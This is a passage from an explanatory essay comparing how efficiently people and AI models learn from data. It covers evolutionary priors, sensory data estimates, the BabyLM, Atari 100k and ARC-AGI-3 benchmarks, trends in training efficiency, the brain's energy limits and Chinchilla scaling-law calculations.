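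The inherited ability gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. In a harder task with photographs, networks with inherited connections began at up to 76% accuracy, then improved no faster than ordinary networks that had reached the same accuracy by training. A head start looks like faster learning only if we measure the time from birth to a given level of skill.

Inherited connections could even slow learning on a new task. Networks that inherited connections for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than untrained networks did. Shuvaev and colleagues got better results when they passed on only the first two layers of a network trained on photographs, which deal with simple visual features. These layers helped a new network learn to read house numbers, and a compressed version of them worked better than an exact copy. A small genome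 may therefore be an advantage if it has room only for general rules and leaves out details specific to one task. But these results come from artificial networks, and the researchers trained the "genome" directly instead of letting it evolve.

### Could evolution have passed on rewards?

Besides the brain's wiring, or architecture, the genome might specify the learning method, which is how connections change with experience. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, suspects that reward and loss functions, the rules that score how well a learner is doing, matter more than either. In a December 2025 interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he argued that AI researchers have neglected these functions. Language models mostly start with one simple goal, predicting the next piece of text. Evolution may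 have given different parts of the brain many different goals, and switched them on at different ages, so that a child learns things in a useful order.

Marblestone drew on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing little, and a mostly innate steering subsystem, which supplies goals and rewards.

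Fear of spiders shows how the steering and learning subsystems might work together. The steering subsystem has its own simple vision, and makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles toward them. Part of the learning subsystem then tries to predict the flinch from everything else the person perceives or thinks about. Soon it reacts even to the sentence "there's a spider on your back". Evolution could produce this response to words by supplying only a crude spider detector and something that could learn to anticipate it.

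The rewards in this proposal would fit easily into the genome. Patel suggested that each reward might be equivalent to a line of code. A thousand lines of 100 characters each would take up 0.1 megabytes, less than one part in 7,000 of the genome's capacity.

Marblestone also pointed to surveys of cells in the mouse brain, which found many more unusual cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex. If evolution wires innate responses directly, it needs distinct kinds of cells that can recognise one another. But nobody knows what most of these cells do, and regions that control hunger or body temperature would need specialised cells even if they contributed nothing to learning.

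There is better evidence that one innate reward, curiosity, could help. EMPA did badly without it. Earlier programs had also failed at Atari games in which rewards are rare, until researchers added a reward for finding something new. With that reward, a program called Agent57 beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a popular test. This shows that curiosity helps a program discover things, but not that it lets the program learn from as few examples as a person. Byrnes himself reportedly thinks that people learn from fewer examples mainly because the brain has a learning method that AI researchers have not discovered.

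### Does a child see more than a language model reads?

Some researchers think that people aren't especially efficient learners, because children receive an enormous amount of information through their senses. The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.15 petabytes through 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second over 16,000 waking hours. That was 57 times the amount of text he assumed for a large language model. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a more recent comparison with all the text on the internet, which LeCun puts at about 10¹⁴ bytes. The child would have taken in only about 12 times that amount.

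The figure for the eyes is probably too high. An essay on the forum LessWrong, which Byrnes disputed in the comments, corrects it with measurements from guinea pigs that Koch and colleagues published in 2006. These suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the essay counts them as 1.2 eyes. That gives 12 million bits per second, or about 300 terabytes by age 12, which the essay estimates is 15 times the information in the text used to train the largest open models. By the same method, a four-year-old would have received only about four times as much information as that text contains. Even these lower estimates include repetitive input, such as the time a child spends looking at the same bedroom wall.

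The main objection is that people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes thinks over 99% of the information reaching the brain is visual. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about a seventh as much information as the model's training text contains. *The data black hole at the center of AI* adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people, and that this does not prevent general intelligence either.

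It is uncertain how much sensory data blindness takes away. The LessWrong essay guesses that the other senses together carry about as much information as vision, in which case a blind child would still receive much more data than the model. But deafblind people also lose hearing, and Byrnes considers them just as capable at anything that doesn't depend on the missing senses. It is hard to believe that the volume of sensory data explains human intelligence if people can lose most of it and still learn so well.

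The content of experience may matter more than the amount. A blind child can still learn by touch that objects are solid, fall when dropped and stay where someone left them. Assumptions of this kind helped EMPA, and they may not take much data to acquire. Children also choose what to pick up and whom to ask, whereas a language model mostly has to learn from whatever text its makers supply.

Childhood experience makes some comparisons unfair. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after more than 15 years of watching things move. Byrnes accepts this but replies that nobody has a general-purpose learning program that could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If experience were all that mattered, he argues, somebody would have built a driverless car that way, because it would have been much easier. The essay's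 author answers that such a program might be too big for a car's computer. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though neither side has an experiment to settle the matter.

### Is evolution like training a model?

People who think human learning depends mostly on priors often compare evolution to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On this view, a model needs so many examples because it has to catch up with millions of years of evolution. Zador similarly suggests that the usual way of training networks could just as well be called "supervised evolution", since it has to do the work of both evolution and learning.

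Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* calculates that if people have heard 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, a single line of descent has heard 730 billion words. That is more than the roughly 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

A language model adjusts its connections in response to the words it is trained on, but a person's genes do not record what the person heard. Even if the entire genome were devoted to language, it could hold less than a hundredth of a bit for each word heard by a line of ancestors over 100,000 years. Natural selection changes genes only through who survives and has children, and that period spans only 4,000 generations.

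*The data black hole at the center of AI* also argues that if pretraining merely makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should learn a new skill from about as few examples as an educated person, but that in practice companies still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. The LessWrong essay replies that a pretrained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt. Models evidently benefit from priors too, but more when they use information in the prompt than when they have to store it permanently.

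Quintin Pope, another writer on AI, thinks evolution is more like a search for good learners (*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, 2023). In his account, a generation of animals is born, carries out billions of steps of learning, and dies, and everything it learned is lost. Differences in reproduction then slightly change the traits of the next generation. In this comparison, training a model corresponds to a single lifetime, and evolution corresponds to researchers trying one design after another.

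This comparison fits the size of the genome better, but a search for good learners can also produce innate knowledge. In Grimmer's model, every mistake a young animal makes carries some risk of death, so evolution favours whatever raises its total chance of surviving childhood:

log(chance of surviving childhood) = sum of log(chance of surviving each day)

Suppose one kind of animal knows what to do at birth and has a 99% chance of surviving each day. Another kind has to learn, and has a 95% chance of surviving each of its first ten days and a 99.5% chance each day after that. After 30 days, 74% of the first kind are alive but only 54% of the second, and the learners need about another two months to catch up. Learning is therefore better than innate knowledge only for a species that lives long enough to make up for the early deaths. Selection for faster learning can also improve the learners'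 odds by shortening the dangerous early period.

Pope and Byrnes both warn against using evolution to predict how AI will develop. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects people to design and understand most of the learning method, while an automatic search adjusts some of its settings. They would then not have to repeat evolution's search or copy its compromises.

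If evolution mainly supplied a way of learning and a few good assumptions, the small size of the genome is encouraging for engineers. Less than a gigabyte of instructions, together with a normal childhood, is enough to produce a person who learns at human speed. But short instructions can still be hard to find, just as nobody could guess a 30-digit password by trying one number after another.

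## How fast do machines learn compared with people?

People bring years of experience to almost anything they learn, so a fair comparison depends on how much experience the machine brings. Engineers can train a network from scratch, starting with random connections, or train a capable model further on a new skill. A finished model can also learn within a session from the text and events in front of it, but its connections do not change, so it loses what it learned when the session ends unless it keeps notes. Machines are furthest behind people when they start from scratch and closest when they learn within a session.

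### How many words does a model need?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads roughly 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. Reaching that total would take 100,000 hours, more than 15 hours a day for 18 years, so most people probably encounter fewer words. Patel estimates that the most advanced language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a millionfold.

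The possible range is much wider than that. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 200 million words are about 270 million tokens. Patel also estimates that the senses together supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The table uses 10 billion and 300 billion as the ends of that range and shows how many times more data the model gets than the person.

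| What counts as the person's experience | Model with 10 trillion tokens | 100 trillion | 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 37,000 | 370,000 | 1.1 million |
| All senses, low estimate | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| All senses, high estimate | 33 | 330 | 1,000 |

The gap is a millionfold only if one counts just words and assumes about 270 trillion tokens of training text. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, a model anyone can download, on about 40 trillion tokens, which makes the gap in words about 150,000-fold.

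The rows for all the senses overstate how efficiently the machine learns compared with people. As Byrnes points out, anyone who counts what a child sees should also count the pictures and video in a model's training data.

These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because the person and the model don't end up at the same level. The model has learned dozens of programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, which no human learns from 200 million words, but it may fail at things a ten-year-old finds easy.

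### Models trained on as much text as a child hears

A fairer comparison is between what a child and a model can do after the same number of words. The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank says that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas "if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

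GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its designers were not trying to save data. Since 2023, researchers have tried to do so in the annual BabyLM Challenge. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, about what a child has encountered by age 13, or 10 million in a harder category. Alex Warstadt and the other organisers reported that in the first round, the winning designs did better on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting easy material first, as Elman had, but mostly gained little from it.

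So a network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But many of the contest's questions only test whether a model can recognise which of two sentences is grammatical, or classify a text after further training. A model can do well on these and still be unable to hold a conversation with a four-year-old.

The networks also needed more repetition than a child does. A child hears each sentence once, although the child's brain may replay some of it later. The rules for the 2024 round limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could train on it, and entries that used more computation tended to score higher. For 2025, the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text.

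### Two hours of Atari

Games make it easier to compare people and machines after equal amounts of experience. In a test called Atari 100k, a program gets 100,000 actions to learn each of 26 old video games. Each action lasts four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the program gets a little under two hours of play per game. The human standard comes from a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours.

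Researchers convert each result to a scale on which random button-pressing scores 0 and the tester scores 1:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

In *Alien*, for example, random play earns about 230 points and the tester earned about 7,100. EfficientZero V2, a program Wang and colleagues published in 2024, earned about 1,500, which gives a normalised score of (1,500 − 230) / (7,100 − 230), or 0.18.

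EfficientZero V2 learns to predict how the game will respond, then uses the predictions to try out moves before making them. It also goes back over earlier play and works out what it should have done. Its median score across the 26 games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, so the researchers called its performance superhuman.

But the program beat the tester on only 15 games. It could get a median above 1 by winning little more than half of the games, and a few very large wins raised the mean. In *Demon Attack* it scored about 23,000 points to the tester's 2,000, which alone added almost half a point to the mean.

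The program wins mostly at games with frequent rewards in which quick reactions matter. It can respond every fifteenth of a second, faster than a person can react to something on a screen, so part of its advantage comes from reaction speed rather than learning. It does worst in games where the player has to explore a maze or complete a long series of steps before earning any reward. In *Private Eye*, where the player must find clues and return stolen objects, it scored 100 points and the tester scored nearly 70,000. On nine of the games, including *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Seaquest*, the tester beat every program in the researchers' comparison.

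In those games, a person can guess from the start that a key or a treasure is worth reaching, the kind of prior that Dubey and colleagues found to matter so much. The program first has to find the reward by chance. The results therefore don't show that people have a better learning method. They do show that human speed is not a ceiling for every task, since a program that starts with no knowledge of spaceships can beat a practised adult after two hours.

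EfficientZero V2 practises in its own simulation as well as in the game. Byrnes argues that comparisons with people should count this simulated practice. When people play chess in their heads, they stop paying attention to the world, so mental practice replaces some real experience. A program can fit any amount of simulated practice between two frames of a real game. EfficientZero V2 therefore learns fast per example, but not necessarily per hour of computation.

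Most game-playing programs aren't designed to learn from few examples. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a program that learned from scratch to craft armour, cast fireballs and fight its way through a dungeon. It earned 71% of the maximum reward after 20 billion steps. A person taking one action per second would have to play continuously for more than 600 years to take that many steps. Researchers have little reason to use fewer steps when a simulator can run the game very fast.

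Recorded play can replace some of this trial and error. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained a program called Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the building game *Minecraft*. It learned to predict what would happen next, practised inside its own predictions, and then mined diamonds, which takes a long sequence of correct actions, without ever having played the real game. Earlier programs did worse with 100 times as much data. Dreamer 4 needed a record of the players' key presses for only 100 of those 2,500 hours, and worked out most of the rest from the video. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work.

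### Teaching a trained model a new skill

Patel argues that a model learns new skills slowly even after reading much of the internet, which should give it an advantage over an untrained network. A student may work through a textbook problem once or twice. In reinforcement learning, a common training method that strengthens whatever led to successful attempts, a model attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, and it gets far more problems than the student.

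The difference in learning speed is hard to express as a ratio because companies choose the number of attempts that gives them the best model for their money, not the fewest that would work. An attempt costs very little compared with a teacher's time, and a single trained model can serve millions of users. Finding the minimum would require reducing the number of attempts until performance fell.

Driving gives a rough comparison for physical skills. Patel says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. Public mileage figures allow a check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion with its driving software on. At an average of 30 miles per hour, Waymo's total is about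 70 times the roughly 93,000 waking hours in 16 years, and Tesla's is about 3,600 times.

Patel's range therefore fits Tesla but not Waymo's real-world driving, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither figure shows how much data the companies needed, because a fleet keeps adding miles after its software can drive, just as an adult keeps adding miles after learning to drive.

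Robots may be the better example, because nobody has enough data yet. According to Patel, a person can learn within hours to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely. Millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to make robots capable of complex, open-ended work. The person already understands objects and tools and only has to learn the controls, while the robot's software has to learn both.

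### Learning from a few games

Machines have improved most visibly at learning within a session. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models by having them play *Earthborne Rangers*, a cooperative board game, ten times. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games, and that they improved nearly as much as people did.

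A study from August 2026, summarised by Fukai (2026) in *Guo ら*, was less favourable to machines. Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 competitive games of three types, and gave the same games to four AI agents designed to improve themselves. At first, players tended to choose whatever move brought the largest immediate gain. After about ten games, people had mostly begun to plan ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on the measure for their game. The agents improved only briefly and inconsistently. They could reflect on what had gone wrong, but Guo and colleagues concluded that they did not turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

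The two results may differ because Epoch AI included newer models, or because the games and measures were different. Both studies come closer than most to testing how much learners that already know a lot learn from each example. But a player who starts badly has more room to improve, so similar gains do not always mean equal ability to learn.

### What does ARC-AGI-3 measure?

The best-known test of learning within a session is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small, unfamiliar games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When the test came out, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

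The score depends on how many actions the model takes to finish each level, compared with a good human player who has not seen the game before. Under the rules at launch, a model that takes more actions than that player receives:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

Squaring the ratio heavily penalises inefficient exploration. If the person needs 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores 25%. If the model takes 100, it scores 1%. It scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

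By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. A model would score 70.3% if it finished every level but took about 19% more actions than the human standard on each, and 79% if it took about 12% more. A model could get the same scores by matching people on most levels and failing the rest. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

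These results show that a trained model can work out an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a capable person. This is evidence that AI systems don't always need thousands of examples to learn something new. But because scores are capped at 100%, the test can't measure how much faster than people a machine might learn.

The score also doesn't count experience from before the first move. A company can train its model on thousands of other games, so that it starts with good guesses about what a coloured block might do. Human players start with such guesses too, so the comparison is still fair in one sense. But the rise from under 1% to over 70% in eight months could come from better starting guesses, a better way of using experience, or both. To find out which, researchers would need to know which games and similar tasks each model had practised on.

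Thinking isn't counted either. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before each move, while most people playing a simple game will just try something. A person who was penalized for every move might also use fewer. The 30-point difference between the two setups for GPT-6.2 Astra is another reason for caution, because the software around a model can affect its score.

### Are training methods becoming more efficient?

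ARC-AGI-3 scores rose quickly, but we can't tell from them whether training now needs less data. Companies track pretraining by measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its own record of these measurements in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower value means better prediction.

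According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40%, then to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They did the analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

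This acceleration may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small dataset, and that a change in how it splits text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

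Broader measures of ability did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices stayed on trend while OpenAI's perplexity departed from it. METR researchers suggest that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, such as step-by-step reasoning.

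Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models that anyone can download and found that newer models were better than older ones with the same perplexity. This improvement was about half as fast as the improvement in the best downloadable models.

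### Less computation is not the same as less data

A model can reach a lower loss without learning more from each example. OpenAI could have used more text, a bigger model or better methods, and even a better method may save only computation. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. Engineers can halve the computation by using half as many parameters or half as much text, but only using less text to reach the same loss makes the learner more sample-efficient.

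Most published estimates of progress are about computation. The three that Byrnes compares in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. In September 2026, the AI company Magic reported a larger gain in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which describes a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

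When engineers choose the best balance of parameters and training text for a given amount of computation, both grow roughly as the square root of that amount. If both models followed that rule, a 50-fold reduction in computation would mean about one-seventh as much text. The actual reduction in text could be larger or smaller, because companies often depart from the rule to make a model cheaper to run.

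*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the effect of better training recipes from the effect of better text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient in computation, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

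Better text came from larger collections and more careful filtering. It helps a model as a better textbook helps a student, without making the student learn any faster. Only the 3.7-fold gain comes from the learner itself. By the square-root rule, that gain would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 1.9, so a model that once needed 100 pages would need 52 after six years, which is slow progress.

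Large models may have gained more than small ones. The two improvements together come to a factor of 44, or about 1.9 per year, while the estimates Byrnes compares range from about 2.8 to 4 per year. Patel and Han think the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for a big model, which has enough capacity to take in mediocre text as well.

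### How much of the gap is real?

In his June 2026 essay, Patel wrote that it is "not clear" that training sample efficiency has improved much in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. One of his reasons is that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best private ones. A competitor can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't copy secret training methods that way. He argues that catching up should be harder if those methods were the main source of progress.

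That inference is fairly weak, since methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. His later experiment with Han is better evidence, at least for small models.

The LessWrong essay discussed in the last section, also from June 2026, takes the opposite view, that most of the gap with people disappears in a fair comparison. Besides the priors and sensory experience that people bring, its author points to companies' goals. Text from the internet has been cheap, so companies had little reason to make models learn more from each page. Patel and Han's article supports this point by noting that companies train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as would be best for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

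Researchers do know some ways to train models on less text. Training a model on the same text four times can work almost as well as training it on four times as much new text. In a 2025 method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns how related documents differ, then writes new variations on the ones it has. This gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. Another team first trained a model on artificial patterns of changing squares, which contained no language, and the model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

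Nobody has shown that these savings multiply when combined, and each is small compared with the 37,000-fold or greater gap in words. Most of them also require extra computation. The essay's author attributes the rest of the gap to the brain itself as well as to unequal starting points. By the author's estimate, the brain has about 15 times as many synapses as one of the largest models has parameters, and bigger networks need less data. The brain also seems to learn by imagining what would happen, as EfficientZero V2 does. The BabyLM networks have neither advantage, so their failure to become anything like a 13-year-old when trained on a child's share of text doesn't rule out this explanation.

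Patel's strongest evidence concerns models that have already finished pretraining, because unequal starting points explain less of the gap there. The strongest evidence against him comes from ARC-AGI-3 and *Earthborne Rangers*, where trained models learned from little experience. These results are compatible with Patel's evidence because the models in those games did not have to store anything permanently. A person who learns a board game still knows it a week later, and can learn another without rereading every move of the first.

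A fairer test would give an experienced programmer and a trained model the same short manual for an unfamiliar programming language and the same 20 exercises. A month later, both would have to write a program without the manual or notes. The model would have to store what it learned in its connections, so its makers would need to train it only on this material. If Patel is right, the model should do much worse than the programmer. The LessWrong author's view implies that most of this difference should disappear if the model's makers can use as much computation as they like on the same material.

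## Which human limits would also bind a machine?

A company can buy more electricity, memory or training text for its model, but human ancestors could not choose to have bigger skulls or longer lives. What we can infer about machines from human limits therefore depends on which of those limits come from the body and which come from learning itself.

### From human limits to machine limits

The opening argument relies on the assumption that whatever kept people from learning faster would also limit a machine. If the limit was a trade-off, selection stopped where a little more speed would have done as much harm as good, or *B′(s)* = *C′(s)* in the earlier notation. The drawbacks of faster learning are different for a machine, so its best speed will usually be different too.

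Suppose each extra unit of learning speed *s* carries a fixed penalty *c*, and the benefit of that unit is proportional to 1/*s*. The best speed is then proportional to 1/*c*, so a machine whose penalty is a tenth of a human's should learn ten times as fast. If the benefit is instead proportional to 1/*s*², the machine should learn only about 3.2 times as fast.

The best learning speed can also be lower for a machine than for a human. Our ancestors benefited from needing few examples because life is short. A person taking in 2,000 words an hour, day and night, would need about 430,000 years to get through 10 trillion tokens. A company can train a model on that much text in months, so learning slowly from each page may suit the model.

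If evolution failed to find a way to make humans learn faster, engineers may be able to get past whatever stopped it, because they don't have to work through small changes that each lead to more offspring.

A limit on people need not be a limit on machines, whether human learning speed is a trade-off or a failure of evolution. If it is a trade-off, a machine that learns faster will have to be worse in some other way, perhaps by using more electricity. If it is a failure of evolution, some improvements could come without a downside.

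The information in the data limits every learner, human or machine. Suppose half of all patients recover from an illness, and a doctor wants to know whether a new drug raises that to 60%. To keep the chance of error at 5% whether or not the drug works, she needs results from about 265 patients. With only 20 patients, even the best guess would be wrong about a third of the time. Someone who already knows a lot about similar drugs could decide sooner, but only because of data that other people collected earlier.

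Most other human limits cost a machine's makers something different, or something they can more easily afford.

| Human limit | Does it bind a machine? | What its makers have to deal with instead |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy | Much less | Electricity bills |
| Skull and birth canal | No | The price of memory, and cooling |
| Lifespan | No | Knowledge that goes out of date |
| Genome size | No | Finding good starting assumptions |
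| Slow neurons | No | Heat, and moving data between memory and processors |
| Noisy or scarce data | Yes | The same problem |
| Interference | Yes, if memories share connections | Storing old examples and training on them again |
| Slow real-world experiments | Yes | Running many at once, or building simulators |

Some machines have limited room for a computer, much as the skull limits the size of the brain. The June 2026 LessWrong essay estimates that the computer in a current Tesla has room for about 32 billion parameters, while a human driver has about 150 trillion synapses. But a carmaker can fit a bigger computer without redesigning the rest of the car.

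A company can start a new model from all the parameters of an old one, so nothing like the small human genome limits what the model can inherit.

### Is the brain already near physical limits?

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while computer chips switch about a million times as fast. In *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that neurons are slow because this saves energy. He thinks the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a computer of its size.

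By this account, a device that worked like a brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed. Power use rises in proportion to speed, so the device would need 10 kilowatts to run 1,000 times as fast and 10 megawatts to run a million times as fast. An animal's head could not survive giving off 10 kilowatts of heat. But at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a machine at 10 kilowatts costs a dollar an hour, which many companies would pay for a mind that worked 1,000 times as fast as a person. So even if neurons run at the best possible speed for an animal, the best speed for a machine could be much higher.

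Nobody can build that device yet. A synapse both stores a connection strength and computes with it, whereas GPUs, the chips used for today's AI, have to fetch each strength from separate memory. Cannell estimates that fetching all the connections of a brain-sized network once would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

But once a chip has fetched a connection strength, it can use it for many copies of the network. With 1,000 copies, the power needed for fetching falls to 300 watts per copy. Cannell concludes that 1,000 current GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at about the brain's speed, but could not run a single copy 1,000 times as fast. Each copy would use roughly a kilowatt, or under $900 of electricity a year.

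The claim that brains are near physical limits is controversial. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to Cannell, who answered that the claim covers only conventional computers, not exotic designs that might waste far less energy. The physicist David Wolpert expects the way neurons send signals to be very far from the theoretical limits (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Jess Riedel, also a physicist, thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is near those limits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

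Neurons may have little room for improvement even if computation in general has plenty. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* argues that adding neurons or making them communicate faster would soon run into limits of noise and energy. Those limits come from how neurons exchange chemicals, which a machine doesn't have to do.

A brain could be very energy-efficient and still need many examples to learn. One reader of Cannell's essay compared the brain to a bird, which flies a long way on few calories but is slower than a jet.

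Cannell also argues that brains make good use of data. The main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Cannell says it reached champion level after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years. But this figure seems to rest on an arithmetic error. Cannell derives it from 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, but the essay gives 4 million. At Cannell's 100 positions per game, the correct total would be up to 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional plays. Cannell also accepts that AlphaZero considered many more imagined moves for each real one than a person does.

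### Would a brain-sized model learn like a person?

Bigger networks need fewer examples, so a model as big as a brain might learn as quickly as a person. Such a model would be about 15 times the size of one of today's largest, according to the LessWrong essay.

A scaling law gives a way to check this. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted the formula:

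*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the model's loss on text it has not seen, and *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data and found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Its own fit has *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366.

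With a fixed budget of 6*ND* operations, the best split is the one where adding 1% to *N* and taking 1% from *D* makes no difference to the loss:

*αA*/*N*^*α* = *βB*/*D*^*β*

The parameter term is then *β*/*α* times as large as the data term, so together they come to (1 + *β*/*α*) × *B*/*D*^*β*. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to fill the whole amount without making the model any worse. If *D′* is the amount of text now needed:

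*B*/*D′*^*β* = (1 + *β*/*α*) × *B*/*D*^*β*

*D*/*D′* = (1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*)

Hoffmann's published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, imply that making a model larger can reduce the text it needs by a factor of at most about 8.5. The exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues give a factor of about 7. So even an infinitely large model would need at least a tenth as much text.

Hoffmann's team also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. By the corrected formula, its limited size added 0.081 to its loss and its limited text added 0.075. A model with 15 times as many parameters could have reached the same loss with about a quarter of the text, and an infinitely large model could have done so with about 190 billion tokens. That is still about 700 times the 270 million tokens that Patel estimates a person receives by adulthood.

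Patel uses this calculation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, with the factor rounded to ten, to argue that people are on a different scaling curve. But that factor assumes a model that starts with the best balance of parameters and text. Companies train some leading models on about 100 times as much text as would be best for their size. These models have far too few parameters for their data, so they would gain more from extra ones. By the same formula, unlimited parameters would reduce the text they need by a factor of about 180, or 140 with Hoffmann's exponents.

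A factor of 180 would shrink the smallest gap in words from 37,000-fold to about 200-fold, and a millionfold gap to about 5,600-fold. Size could therefore explain more of the difference than Patel suggests. But even if the brain were infinitely large, the formula would still leave most models learning far less efficiently from words than people do.

### Can the formula be trusted that far?

Nobody has trained an infinitely large model, so the calculation relies on the formula being right for models with many parameters and little text, where it fits worst. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models trained on very little text for their size, because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Hoffmann's advice on how to divide a computing budget, but that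 advice concerns models whose size and amount of text are well balanced.

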